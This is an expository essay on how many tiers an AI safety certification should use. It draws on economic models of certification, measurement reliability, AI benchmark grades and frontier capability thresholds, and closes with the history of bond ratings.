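# How Many Tiers an AI Safety Certification Should Have

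## What a safety grade tells its reader

A safety certification is a published judgment of how safe a product, service or organisation is, made by someone other than the seller. This party, the certifier, measures quality and publishes some or all of its findings. Under exact grading, it publishes the measured score itself, such as 83 out of 100. Under coarse grading, it publishes only the tier the score falls into. Tiers are ordered classes, and a cutoff is the score or condition that separates one tier from the next. Pass/fail is the coarsest grading, with two tiers and one cutoff.

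Grading is much older than AI. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives an early American example, the wheat-grading system that the Chicago Board of Trade established in 1848.

### Why buyers, insurers and regulators lean on certifiers

Buyers turn to a certifier when they cannot judge quality for themselves. A hospital patient may not know, even afterwards, whether the staff caused a bad outcome, and having heart surgery once gives a patient little experience to judge by next time. A certifier has testing skills that the buyer lacks, can pool the experience of many customers, and reports on every seller in the same format. Safety is even harder for buyers to judge with AI models, because much of the evidence is internal to the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that without outside checks, careful developers bear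 the cost of safety work while careless ones make similar claims for less. A buyer who cannot tell them apart has no reason to pay the careful developer more.

Insurers have even founded certifiers. In 1894 the National Board of Fire Underwriters set up the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. Dranove and Jin also note that many insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without a credential. AI has no settled arrangement of this kind. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers becoming less willing to cover the risk, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits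 might restore some of that cover by giving underwriters the standardised data they need to price a policy.

A regulator can make a certificate a condition of sale, which keeps products that fail off the market, or it can require sellers only to publish their results and leave customers to avoid the bad products. Either way, outside certifiers spare the government from employing all the technical expertise itself. But everyone who relies on a certifier depends on its incentives, and sellers often pay its fee. In a model from *Certification Design with Common Values*, the design that is best for the certifier discloses only part of what a regulator would want disclosed.

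### Safety grades, capability thresholds and assurance levels

AI developers, benchmark makers and auditors all publish ordered levels, but these describe different things, though a newcomer could easily take them for rival versions of one scale.

A safety grade rates how safe a system is. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, awards one of five grades on AILuminate, a test of how chat systems respond to hazardous prompts. It counts the responses that violate its standard and compares the count with that of a reference system. A system with more than three times as many violations as the reference is graded "Poor", and one with more than one and a half times as many is "Fair". A system with between half and one and a half times as many is "Good", and one with less than half as many is "Very Good". "Excellent" requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of responses.

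A capability threshold marks how dangerous a model would have to be, without safeguards, for its developer to say it needs stronger ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and then needs adequate safeguards before deployment. It reaches "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new routes, and then needs them during development as well. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The finding concerned Astra's abilities and did not address how safe a customer would be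 using it with finished safeguards in place.

Names add to the confusion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called the protections required by its original policy "AI Safety Levels", as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. A higher level therefore meant heavier protection around a more dangerous model, which is nearly the opposite of what a reader would expect from a safety grade. Tiers in legislation usually resemble capability thresholds. Bommasani, for example, argues in *Drawing Lines*, a 2023 essay on how governments should sort general-purpose models, that tiers should be set by the scrutiny a model's impact warrants.

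An assurance level indicates how thorough the assessment was, and so how sure the assessor can be of its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI audits, ranging from a check of one system over a few weeks to continuous verification designed to catch deliberate deception. They point out that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

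One model could therefore cross the High threshold for cybersecurity, earn "Very Good" for its chat responses and be audited at the lowest assurance level without contradiction. The calculations below mainly concern safety grades, but the points about measurement error and decisions also apply to capability thresholds.

### How much each extra tier adds

Suppose that the quality of the products in a market runs evenly from 0 to 1 and that the certifier measures it without error. A reader who sees no grade can do no better than guess the average, 0.5. The variance, which is the average squared distance between the truth and the guess, measures how wrong that guess tends to be. Over an even stretch of width w, with the guess at the midpoint, it comes to

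(1/w) ∫ t² dt, taken from −w/2 to w/2, = w²/12.

With no grade w is 1 and the variance is 1/12. Now let the certifier cut the range into n equal tiers. A reader who learns the tier guesses its midpoint, and the uncertainty that remains is that of a stretch of width 1/n, namely 1/(12n²). Dividing by the original 1/12 leaves 1/n², so the grade has removed a share of

1 − 1/n².

Compared with no grade, a two-tier pass/fail grade removes 75% of the variance. A third tier raises that to 89%, a fourth to 94% and a fifth to 96%.

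Squaring the errors makes coarse grades look somewhat better in these numbers. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures error in ordinary units of quality. With n tiers, it falls only to 1/n of its starting value. Pass/fail cuts the typical error from 0.29 to 0.14, and five tiers cut it to 0.06. Someone who cares about error in ordinary units has more reason to want the third, fourth and fifth tiers than the percentages imply.

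Economists found the same formula while studying how to ration electricity. In a shortage, power should go to the customers who value it most, but ranking every customer would take an endless number of priority classes. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, studied contracts that fix each customer's place in the order and showed that the loss from using n classes instead of a full ranking shrinks in proportion to 1/n². Chao and Wilson (1987), in *Priority Service*, had already found that several classes are enough for most of the gain. Shao (2016), in *Generalized coarse matching*, extended the 1/n² bound to a wider set of matching problems.

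McAfee (2002), in *Coarse Matching*, asked how well two classes perform. Let x be the value a customer places on having electricity, y the probability of getting it, and x times y the benefit, with x and y both spread evenly from 0 to 1. Random allocation yields an average benefit of ½ × ½ = 1/4. A perfect ranking pairs each x with an equal y and yields the average of x², which is 1/3. Two equal classes randomly pair x and y values within the lower halves, where both average 1/4, and within the upper halves, where both average 3/4. The average benefit is then ½(1/16 + 9/16) = 5/16. Two classes therefore gain 1/16 over random allocation, which is 75% of the 1/12 gained by a perfect ranking.

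This agrees with the variance calculation because, when both sides have the same distribution, the share of the matching gain that the classes capture equals the share of the variance that a grade removes. The benefit under any set of classes is then the average of the squared class means, and subtracting the result of random matching (the square of the overall mean) leaves the variance between classes.

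### Skewed quality and rare disasters

In practice, quality is seldom evenly distributed, but McAfee proved that a single cutoff at the mean still captures at least half of the possible gain if both distributions meet two conditions. If F(x) is the share of cases below x and f(x) is the density of cases at x, then F/f must rise with x and (1 − F)/f must fall. Roughly, the density can't change too abruptly and the tails can't be too heavy. For normal distributions, the cutoff captures 2/π of the possible gain, or about 64%.

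The position of the cutoff matters more when quality is skewed. Expected losses from accidents, for example, might follow an exponential distribution, with most cases near zero and a long tail of larger ones. For this distribution, a cutoff at the mean removes 58% of the variance. The best single cutoff, at about 1.6 times the mean, removes 65% and puts only a fifth of the cases in the upper tier.

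The placement of the cutoff matters much more when disasters are rare. If 10 of 1,000 AI systems each carry an expected loss of $100 million and the other 990 carry none, a certifier that ranks them correctly but cuts at the median puts the 10 dangerous systems in a tier with 490 harmless ones. Readers then assign an expected loss of $2 million to every system in that tier, which is wrong for all 500, and the grade removes only about 1% of the variance in expected loss. If the certifier instead puts the 10 in a tier of their own, two tiers remove all of the variance.

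That example favors pass/fail because all its disasters are the same size. McAfee also describes a family of heavy-tailed distributions that violate the two conditions. As the tails grow heavier, the best cutoff moves toward the extremes, and the share that two classes capture falls toward zero. For accidents, this means the worst cases can differ from one another by more than all the ordinary cases do, so a single "dangerous" tier would group a costly failure with a catastrophe. A certifier grading such a market would do better to put extra cutoffs at the dangerous end than to space them evenly. Variance is also an imperfect guide here because it counts overrating a system and underrating one as equal errors, and few people worried about catastrophe would agree.

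### The limit set by measurement error

So far the certifier has measured perfectly. Test theory, the branch of statistics behind school and psychological examinations, offers a way to count how many levels an imperfect test can tell apart. It starts from reliability, R, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the things tested. The remainder is error. Wright (1996), in *Reliability and Separation*, converts reliability into a separation index,

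G = √(R/(1 − R)),

which equals the standard deviation of true quality divided by the standard deviation of the error. A test with R = 0.8 has G = 2, so real differences are typically twice the size of the errors.

Wright and Masters (2002), in *Number of Person or Item Strata*, turn G into a number of levels. Two measurements each carry an error, so their difference has an error √2 times as large. To be 95% confident that the difference is real, it has to exceed 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, errors. They round this up to three and place the centres of neighbouring levels three errors apart. Fisher (1992), in *Reliability, Separation, Strata Statistics*, supplies the rest of the derivation: nearly all true values lie within a range four true standard deviations wide, and one error's width allows for the blurring of the observed scores. Dividing that range by three errors gives

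distinguishable levels = (4G + 1)/3.

A reliability of 0.8 supports three levels, and 0.9, where G is 3, supports about four. Five levels require a reliability of about 0.92, and ten require about 0.98. A stricter reading uses G itself as the number of levels, which allows only two at 0.8 and three at 0.9. Wright preferred that version in the classroom. Winsteps' *Reliability and separation of measures* gives both answers as a range.

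A test's reliability depends on the population being tested. If the error stays the same and the standard deviation of the products' true scores halves, a test with R = 0.8 drops to 0.5, and by the formula it no longer separates two full levels. Leading AI models may well vary this little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several of them scored "Very Good" or "Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use. A test that easily separates safe systems from unsafe ones may still be unable to rank the safe ones.

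The formula's spacing of three errors is a convention borrowed from significance testing, and finer grades can still be useful. A buyer choosing between two systems one tier apart will on average do better with the higher one, even when they differ by less than three errors. The table gives the share of the variance in true quality that a grade removes, first without error and then, for normally distributed quality and error, at a reliability of 0.8. The normal columns assume the best possible cutoffs.

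| Tiers | Even quality, no error | Normal quality, no error | Normal quality, R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 81% | 65% |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 71% |
| 5 | 96% | 92% | 74% |
| Exact score | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In the last column, even the exact score leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained. A certifier already using five tiers would gain 6 points by publishing exact scores, but 9 by keeping the five tiers and raising reliability from 0.8 to 0.9.

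Adding tiers also causes more products to be misgraded. If quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the test's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula supports eight levels, but each cutoff still leaves about 4% of all products on the wrong side. Pass/fail therefore misgrades about 4% of products, and five equal tiers misgrade about 16%. Each mistake moves a product only one tier up or down, but sellers whose products are graded too low will notice.

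### One decision or many

Variance measures how well a reader can guess quality, but most people consult a grade to make a decision. For example, a hospital might buy an AI system only if its quality exceeds 0.7, and benefit by the amount above 0.7. Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. With exact scores, the hospital buys in the top 30% of cases and gains an average of 0.045 over all cases. A pass/fail grade with the cutoff at 0.7 leads to the same purchases and the same average gain, so exact scores give this hospital no extra benefit.

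A badly placed cutoff can substantially reduce the hospital's gain. With pass/fail at 0.5, the hospital buys everything that passes, including systems between 0.5 and 0.7, and its gain falls to 0.025. Adding tiers doesn't reliably fix this. Three equal tiers raise the gain to 0.044, but five raise it only to 0.040, because the tier from 0.6 to 0.8 straddles the hospital's threshold of 0.7 and its average system is worth nothing to the hospital. Five tiers do clearly better than three on the variance measure but worse for this buyer.

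A second reader, perhaps a firm with a low-stakes use, might draw its line at 0.3. One cutoff can no longer serve both readers. Two cutoffs, at 0.3 and 0.7, let each reader decide as well as it could with exact scores, and a third at 0.5 would change neither decision. In general, if readers draw their lines at k different places, the certification needs k cutoffs, and so k + 1 tiers, to serve them all as well as exact scores would.

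If the lines are spread evenly along the whole range, the average benefit to readers rises with the square of the quality they expect, and a grade again delivers 1 − 1/n² of the benefit. The variance calculation therefore also measures how much a grade helps readers make decisions when their needs differ as widely as possible. An insurer setting premiums is in much the same position, since every change in expected loss calls for a slightly different price. A regulator deciding whether to permit a release is more like the hospital.

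*Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023) works out where to place a fixed number of cutoffs between tiers. When quality and stakes are both uniform, equal tiers are best. Otherwise, tiers should be narrower where cases are common and where a small change in belief is most likely to change what the reader does. In the paper's purchase example, quality is uniformly distributed, and a buyer faces a price of 0.3 plus an uncertain extra cost that is usually close to zero. The best tiers are narrowest around 0.3, where a small difference in quality is most likely to change the buyer's decision, and broad at the far end.

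A certifier can follow this advice only if it knows what its readers will do with the grade, and AI certifiers often have to guess. A certifier also has to maintain every cutoff it adds, even one that changes no reader's decision. Bommasani lists the questions that tiers raise for a regulator, including who decides which tier a developer belongs in and how to revise the cutoffs as the technology changes.

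## Why a certifier may say less than it knows

In the calculations so far, every product got a grade. But most certification is voluntary, so a seller who expects an embarrassing grade can choose not to apply. The choice of tiers therefore affects which products get graded, and a fine scale can leave buyers knowing less than a coarse one would. A certifier that charges fees can also earn more by being vague.

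### When silence gives a seller away

Suppose first that there is no certifier. Each seller knows its product's quality and can prove it for free. Buyers believe the proof and pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Quality again runs evenly from 0 to 1. If nobody discloses, every product sells for the average, 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 would rather disclose. Once they have, the remaining products average only 0.25, so sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 now want to disclose too. That lowers the average to 0.125, and so on. In the end, only a seller at exactly 0 has nothing to gain from disclosure, and buyers know the quality of every product.

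Economists call this unraveling. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits the argument to Viscusi (1978), Grossman and Hart (1980), and separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. If the argument held generally, nobody would need to design tiers, because good sellers would publish their exact scores and buyers would assume the worst of any seller who didn't.

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that full disclosure breaks down when disclosure costs something. A seller at quality x who pays c for proof nets x − c. If everyone below x stays silent, a silent seller gets their average, x/2. These payoffs are equal at x = 2c, so at a cost of 0.2 everyone below 0.4 stays silent.

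It also breaks down when some sellers have no evidence to show, a case that Dye analysed in 1985. Let u be the share of sellers without evidence, whatever their quality, and P the price that a silent seller gets. Sellers who have evidence of quality below P hide it. The silent group then contains the u sellers without evidence, who average 1/2, and the (1 − u)P sellers who are hiding something, who average P/2. So

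P = [u/2 + (1 − u)P²/2] / [u + (1 − u)P],

which gives P = √u/(1 + √u). If a quarter of sellers have nothing to show, a silent seller gets 1/3, and everyone with evidence of a worse product hides among them. Something similar could easily happen with AI models. A developer that publishes no result for some safety test may have a bad one, or may never have run the test, and outsiders often can't tell which.

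Who orders the certificate also matters. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that a buyer who could have commissioned a test and didn't has learned nothing about the product. But a seller's failure to get certified suggests that the seller has something to hide.

### Charging everyone and revealing almost nothing

A certifier can profit from that suspicion. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a monopoly certifier that learns what sellers know and then chooses what to tell buyers. In some markets, its best policy is to reveal only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the surplus.

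If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the certifier can charge a fee of 1/2 and give the same certificate to every seller who pays, except the very worst. Buyers expect all the other sellers to be certified, so they pay 1/2, the average quality, for a certified product. They assume an uncertified product is the worst one and pay nothing for it. Sellers therefore end up with zero whether or not they buy a certificate, and at a fee of 0.49 they would strictly prefer to buy one. The certifier collects the whole value of the market, and buyers know no more than before. Without the certifier, every seller would have sold at 1/2 and kept the money.

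This certifier would earn much less if it told buyers more. If it published exact scores for a fee t, the earlier cost calculation would apply with t in place of c, and only sellers above 2t would pay. Revenue would be t(1 − 2t), which is at most 1/8. A pass/fail certificate earns more. With the cutoff at p, passing products average (1 + p)/2 and the others average p/2, so a pass is worth 1/2 to a seller at any cutoff. The certifier can therefore keep the fee at 1/2 while lowering the cutoff to bring in more customers, and it earns the most when the cutoff is as close to zero as possible.

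This depends on buyers treating a missing certificate as a bad sign. If they read nothing into it, they would pay 1/2 for uncertified products as well, and no seller would need the certifier. It also depends on there being only one certifier. A seller at 0.9 keeps nothing under the monopoly, but would keep 0.8 if a rival offered exact grades for 0.1. As the better sellers leave, the average quality of products with the vague certificate falls, which gives the next-best sellers reason to leave too. Lizzeri found that competition can lead to full revelation, but it can also have the opposite effect, as with ratings shopping in the bond market.

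Quesada and Peyrache, in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, connect the monopoly result to buyers who are indifferent to risk. With such buyers, the certifier can't increase the total surplus, so it has no reason to disclose. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, instead let sellers be partly ignorant of their own quality. In their main example, a seller knows only the probability θ that its product is good, and buyers decide how much to buy based on how likely they think that is, so a seller believed to be of type θ earns θ². An empty certificate sold at one price would bring in 1/4 per seller. Suppose the certifier instead offers the same certificate at many prices, and buyers can see what each seller paid. If buyers expect a seller of type θ to pay θ², the payment reveals θ, and average revenue rises to 1/3.

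So this monopolist reveals everything that sellers already know but provides little new test information. Better sellers gain more from an informative test, so if the certifier included one in the package meant for weaker sellers, it would have to leave the better ones some profit to stop them from buying that package. In the example, it supplies no test information. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should push for more testing, since the market will already reveal what sellers know. This version of the problem seems more relevant to AI, because developers are often unsure how a model will behave until they test it.

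### A certifier that only wants to inform

Many certifiers collect detailed measurements but publish only that a product passed. Greed can't explain every such case, since nonprofits controlled 209 of the 363 environmental and social labelling schemes on a 2009 list. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) found that a certifier that cared only about informing the public would still withhold the details, provided that applying is voluntary and costs the applicant something.

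In this model, the certifier measures quality perfectly and tries to minimise the variance buyers are left with. Sellers know the quality of their own products. Applying takes each seller time and trouble worth c, and sellers apply if the grade raises the price of their product by at least c. Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Under exact grading, the marginal applicant is the seller at 2c, as before. Buyers know the quality of everything above 2c and can only guess c, the average, for everything below. The variance that remains, counted over the whole market, is

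∫ (q − c)² dq, taken from 0 to 2c, = 8c³/12.

Now let the certifier add a single "pass" tier for quality between c and 2c, and keep exact grades above 2c. Products in the pass tier average 1.5c and uncertified ones average 0.5c. A pass therefore raises a seller's price by exactly c, which just covers the cost of applying, so the sellers between c and 2c come in. Those above 2c still want their exact grades. Buyers now face two groups of width c where they used to face one of width 2c, and the variance falls to

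c³/12 + c³/12 = 2c³/12,

a quarter of what it was.

The sellers between c and 2c wouldn't have applied if the certifier had given exact grades. A seller just above c would have paid c for a grade of about c, leaving it with almost nothing. In the pass tier, buyers can't distinguish that seller from one at nearly 2c, so applying is worthwhile.

The third option is plain pass/fail. Its best cutoff is 0.5, which leaves a variance of 1/48. Since a pass raises the price by 1/2 wherever the cutoff is, sellers will accept this scheme at any cost up to 1/2. The table shows the share of sellers who apply under each scheme and, after the comma, the share of the original variance of 1/12 that remains.

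| Cost of applying | Exact grades | Pass tier with exact grades above it | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% apply, 0.8% remains | 90% apply, 0.2% remains | 50% apply, 25% remains |
| 0.2 | 60%, 6.4% | 80%, 1.6% | 50%, 25% |
| 0.3 | 40%, 22% | 70%, 5.4% | 50%, 25% |
| 0.4 | 20%, 51% | 60%, 13% | 50%, 25% |
| 0.5 | 0%, 100% | 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% |

As the cost approaches 1/2, the exact grades start so near the top of the range that almost nobody earns one, and the mixed scheme turns into pass/fail. Pass/fail beats exact grading when the cost is above about 0.31, but with this even distribution it never beats the mixed scheme.

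The pass tier in this example leaves no reader worse off, whatever decision the grade is for, because every product that had an exact grade keeps it and the certifier has only split the uncertified group in two. Other distributions force a trade-off. If poor products are common and good ones rare, a pass tier may attract applicants only if the certifier also includes some better products, which then lose their exact grades. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, for every distribution they allow, some coarse scheme still beats exact grading. If the new tier is very narrow, grouping its members loses almost no information, while the uncertified group shrinks immediately. When quality has the density 2 − 2q, which falls steadily as q rises from 0 to 1, pass/fail becomes the best scheme once the cost exceeds about 0.41. When the density is 2q, and good products are common, nobody applies for exact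 grades at a cost above 1/3, but a pass/fail scheme can attract applicants at costs up to 2/3.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that the best scheme always has one coarse pass tier, either alone or with exact grades above it. A scheme with, say, Silver and Gold tiers can't do better, because the reason for being vague applies only at the bottom of the scale. If a Silver award is worth the cost of applying, a Gold award is worth more than the cost, so the certifier could publish exact scores for some Gold products without losing any applicants.

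Harbaugh and Rasmusen find one important exception, which arises when buyers already expect more of some firms than of others. A firm with a strong reputation won't pay for a B that would lower buyers' opinion of it, but an obscure firm might gladly pay for the same B. If the certifier has to use a single scale for both, the most informative one can have several coarse grades and no exact scores, and reputable firms will apply only when they expect an A. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's example is LEED, the rating system for green buildings, which has four levels from Certified to Platinum. A certifier of AI systems might face a similar mix, with a few famous developers and many small firms that buyers barely know.

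*Certification Design with Common Values* reaches a similar design for a different reason. In its model, sellers don't know their quality beforehand, and a profit-seeking certifier sets the fee. A very precise test lets the certifier charge so much that only some sellers buy it. A regulator who wants an informed market may therefore make the test less precise by grouping all results below a cutoff together and revealing only those above it exactly. The fee then falls, every seller gets certified, and buyers are better informed.

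### Applicants who try the hardest certifier first

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that sellers know what grade they will get, so nobody fails. In *Fear of Rejection?* (2013), Farhi, Lerner and Tirole assume that sellers don't know, and that a seller rejected by one certifier can try another. Their main example is academic publishing, where an author rejected by a leading journal sends the paper to a lesser one without mentioning the first attempt.

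In the model, a product is excellent, acceptable or worthless. A demanding certifier approves only excellent products, while a lenient one approves both excellent and acceptable products. Each round of certification takes time. In an example without worthless products, half the products are excellent and half are acceptable. An excellent product is worth 100 to buyers and an acceptable one 40, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. A sale one round later is worth a tenth less to the seller.

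Suppose every seller goes straight to the lenient certifier. Half the products it certifies would have passed the demanding certifier, and buyers pay 70 for any of them. A seller who tries the demanding certifier first passes half the time and sells for 100. Otherwise the seller goes to the lenient certifier a round later and still gets 70, because buyers don't know about the rejection. After the delay, that 70 is worth 63. The average is 81.5, which is more than 70, so every seller does the same. Then every product with a lenient certificate has failed the demanding certifier, and buyers pay only 40 for it, worth 36 after the delay. Sellers now average 68, less than if they had all gone straight to the lenient certifier. But no seller gains by switching back alone, since a product taken straight to the lenient certifier would sell for 40.

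This is the stigma that Farhi and colleagues describe. As more sellers aim high, a lower-tier certificate looks worse, which gives sellers still more reason to aim high. Sellers are more likely to aim for a lower tier if they are impatient or think that others might learn of a rejection.

A regulator might make certifiers publish rejections to protect buyers. In the example, a seller who tried the demanding certifier would then average 68, even if nobody else tried it, because buyers would know about a rejection and pay 40. Going straight to the lenient certifier brings 70, so every seller does that. Sellers gain 2 on average, but buyers lose information, because all products now have the same certificate, while before the rule certificates distinguished excellent products from acceptable ones.

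That doesn't necessarily make buyers worse off. In the example, they pay the full expected value and break even under both rules. In another case Farhi and colleagues consider, with two kinds of buyers, the rule can help or hurt them depending on how the seller changes its price. They acknowledge that the argument for publishing rejections would be stronger if buyers were naive enough to overlook that some might be hidden. Certifiers won't publish rejections voluntarily, because applicants prefer secrecy and a demanding certifier with market power benefits when its rivals' certificates carry a stigma.

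A single certifier can solve the sellers' problem by offering more tiers. If it measured quality once and awarded either grade, sellers would receive 100 or 40 with no delay, an average of 70. In the example, they would prefer this to trying the two certifiers in turn as long as the finer grading cost less than 2 extra. Farhi and colleagues expect multi-tier grading where it is cheap, where sellers are in a hurry, and where sellers don't mind having their exact quality known. The stigma could return, though, if a multi-tier scheme asked applicants to name the tier they wanted and let them privately reapply for a lower one.

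### Sellers who choose their own test

The seller often decides what to test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who doesn't yet know the quality of its product, privately picks one of several tests, sees the result and then decides whether to show it to buyers. Any test may fail to produce a usable result, so buyers can't be sure that a seller who shows no result is hiding one. They learn which test the seller picked only if the seller shows them the result.

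A seller can gain from its choice of test because buyers don't know which test it used when it stays silent. If they always knew, the average price over all outcomes would equal the average quality, whichever test it was. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, there is a one-in-four chance of no result, and buyers expect sellers to use a pass/fail test with the cutoff at 0.5. A pass then sells for 0.75 and a silent seller gets 0.35, which averages out to 0.5. If a seller secretly switches to a test with the cutoff at 1/3, it passes half the time and sells for 2/3. The rest of the time it is silent and still gets 0.35, although buyers would pay only 1/3 if they knew about the switch. Its average price rises to about 0.508.

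Sellers can profit in this way from any test except the one that gives a silent seller the lowest price when buyers interpret silence correctly. Sellers must therefore use that test in equilibrium, a result DeMarzo and his coauthors call the minimum principle. In the example, it puts the pass/fail cutoff at 1/3, which is also the price a silent seller gets.

A seller would earn the same on average with an exact score as with pass/fail. The seller would reveal scores above 1/3 and hide those below. Products with hidden scores would again sell for 1/3, and those with revealed scores would sell for 2/3 on average, as they do with a simple pass. The extra detail shifts money from the weaker passing products to the stronger ones, which doesn't benefit, on average, a seller who doesn't yet know which it has. If the exact score costs more to produce or is more likely to fail, sellers will pick pass/fail.

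They will also pick a test that is too easy. A product just above 1/3 is worth about as much as the average product whose seller stays silent, yet buyers pay 2/3 for it because it passed. Their estimate would be more accurate if it had failed. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a planner who wants prices to match quality would raise the standard. In the example, the best cutoff is about 0.58, halfway between the average quality of the products that pass and that of the rest. It raises the share of variance removed from 33% to 46%. If testing costs some sellers more than others, a higher standard also saves money because fewer sellers pay for tests.

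Those gains are measured against another pass/fail test. A planner who could make sellers use the exact test, while still letting them hide bad results, would remove 56% of the variance in this example. A minimum standard is therefore a second-best remedy, useful when exact scores are too expensive or unreliable.

The more often tests give a result, the lower the cutoff sellers choose. If tests always gave a result, the cutoff would drop to the bottom of the range and a pass would mean nothing, which connects the model back to Lizzeri. A monopoly certifier in this model sets a higher standard than sellers would choose for themselves, because it charges more and tests fewer of them. Sellers with private reasons for optimism may pick a harder test to set themselves apart from the others.

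### Compulsory, cheap or misread

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument is about getting sellers to apply, so it doesn't hold when certification is mandatory. If every seller must submit to measurement and let the certifier publish the result, exact grades inform buyers best. The labels Harbaugh and Rasmusen examined fit this. Of 174 voluntary eco-labels in OECD countries, only five had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five of the mandatory labels they found had fine or exact grades. Product-review websites, which don't need a manufacturer's permission, also usually publish detailed scores. Five mandatory labels are not many, and governments may have other reasons to prefer detail, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that consumers can't cope with exact numbers. The US Federal Trade Commission considered that idea when the Energy Policy Act of 2005 directed it to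 look at replacing the figures on its mandatory appliance label with stars. It ran its own tests and found that consumers learned most from exact energy costs.

A low cost of applying also weakens the argument. At a cost of 0.05 in the example above, exact grading leaves 0.1% of the variance, and no coarse scheme can noticeably improve on that. Whether a cost is low depends on how much revenue a better grade adds for the seller. An audit lasting several weeks might be trivial for a developer with a billion users but prohibitive for a start-up, so the same exact scale could attract the large developer and deter the start-up.

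All these models also assume that readers understand the grading scheme and work out the average quality behind each grade. Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026), in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, tested this with 926 Americans who acted as hiring managers, about half of whom had taken part in hiring at work. The researchers had given a 20-question maths test to 200 students and recent graduates and chosen 18 of them as job candidates. Each manager saw the gender and test grade of nine candidates, guessed their test scores, and offered them wages. The researchers used candidates' scores on the maths section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, as a proxy for true ability, and managers earned more the closer their wage offers came to those scores.

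The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three grading schemes. One had nine grades from C− to A+. The second grouped the same candidates into B−, B and B+, and the third into A−, A and A+. The two short scales divided the candidates at the same points, so they carried the same information under different names. The researchers told the managers about all three schemes and that they applied to the same candidates.

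Managers understood this, at least when asked directly. Those who saw Bs put the cutoffs at about 62%, 72% and 79% of questions correct, and those who saw As put them at 62%, 73% and 81%. But when they judged individual candidates, they guessed 68%, 76% and 86% for the three B grades and 72%, 80% and 90% for the equivalent A grades, as though an unusually able group had earned the As. Their wage offers also averaged 12 to 14 SAT points higher under the A scheme than under either of the others.

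The short scales also moved money from the best candidates to the worst. Compared with the nine-grade scheme, the top third of candidates lost 39 points in wage offers when they got Bs and 18 when they got As, while the bottom third gained 51 and 63 respectively. Overall, the gap between wage and ability was about 22% of the average wage with nine grades and about 1.5 percentage points wider with three. One likely reason the difference was so small is that the test was a weak guide to ability. Its correlation with SAT scores in the candidate pool was 0.54, so even exact test scores would have explained only about 29% of the variance in SAT scores.

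Managers gave far too much weight to grades under every scheme. The researchers calculated that a manager who combined the evidence correctly would have put about a quarter of the weight on the grade and the rest on what they already believed about the candidates. The actual weight on the grade was 92% with nine grades, 57% with the three Bs and 73% with the three As. If buyers react the same way to product grades, a certifier has a temptation that the theory leaves out, because it can make its customers look better, and so attract more of them, by giving its tiers more flattering names.

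With less information, managers also relied more on their preconceptions. Some had said beforehand that they expected men to do better at maths, and others expected women to. Under the nine-grade scheme, each SAT point of expected difference between the sexes moved the wage gap by 0.32 points. The figure doubled to 0.64 with the three As and rose to 0.55 with the three Bs, though the evidence for the smaller increase is borderline. Buyers of AI systems also have preconceptions, mostly about developers. If they respond as these managers did, a coarse safety grade will make them rely more on a developer's reputation, which will disadvantage a little-known firm with a safer product.

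## Bond ratings: finer grades and inflated ones

Bond investors have used safety grades for more than a century. In 1982 one of the main rating agencies doubled its number of tiers at once. The borrowers and their debts stayed the same, so economists could study the effect of the extra tiers. About 25 years later, the main agencies gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage investments that soon failed.

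### The scale, the fee and the line

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Its rating is a certifier's opinion of how likely the borrower, known as the issuer, is to repay in full and on time. John Moody published the first ratings of company securities in 1909, in a book that gave letter grades to most listed US railroad bonds. Three certifiers, called rating agencies, now dominate the business: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

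Moody's letters run from Aaa through Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, Caa and Ca to C. S&P and Fitch use AAA, AA, A, BBB and so on. Most letters are split into three notches, which Moody's marks with numbers (A1, A2, A3) and the other two mark with plus and minus signs (A+, A, A−). This gives about two dozen tiers. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor (2024) point out in *Can information imprecision be valuable?* that the probability of default is continuous and that agencies could publish finer ratings. *The information value of credit rating reports* suggests that some of the missing detail may be in the written report that goes with a rating.

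Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription. Since the early 1970s the issuers have paid, and Moody's *Our Business* calls them "issuer clients". Biswas and colleagues cite average fees of 0.06% to 0.08% of the amount issued. For S&P, that came to about $12,450 on an average issue of $16 million.

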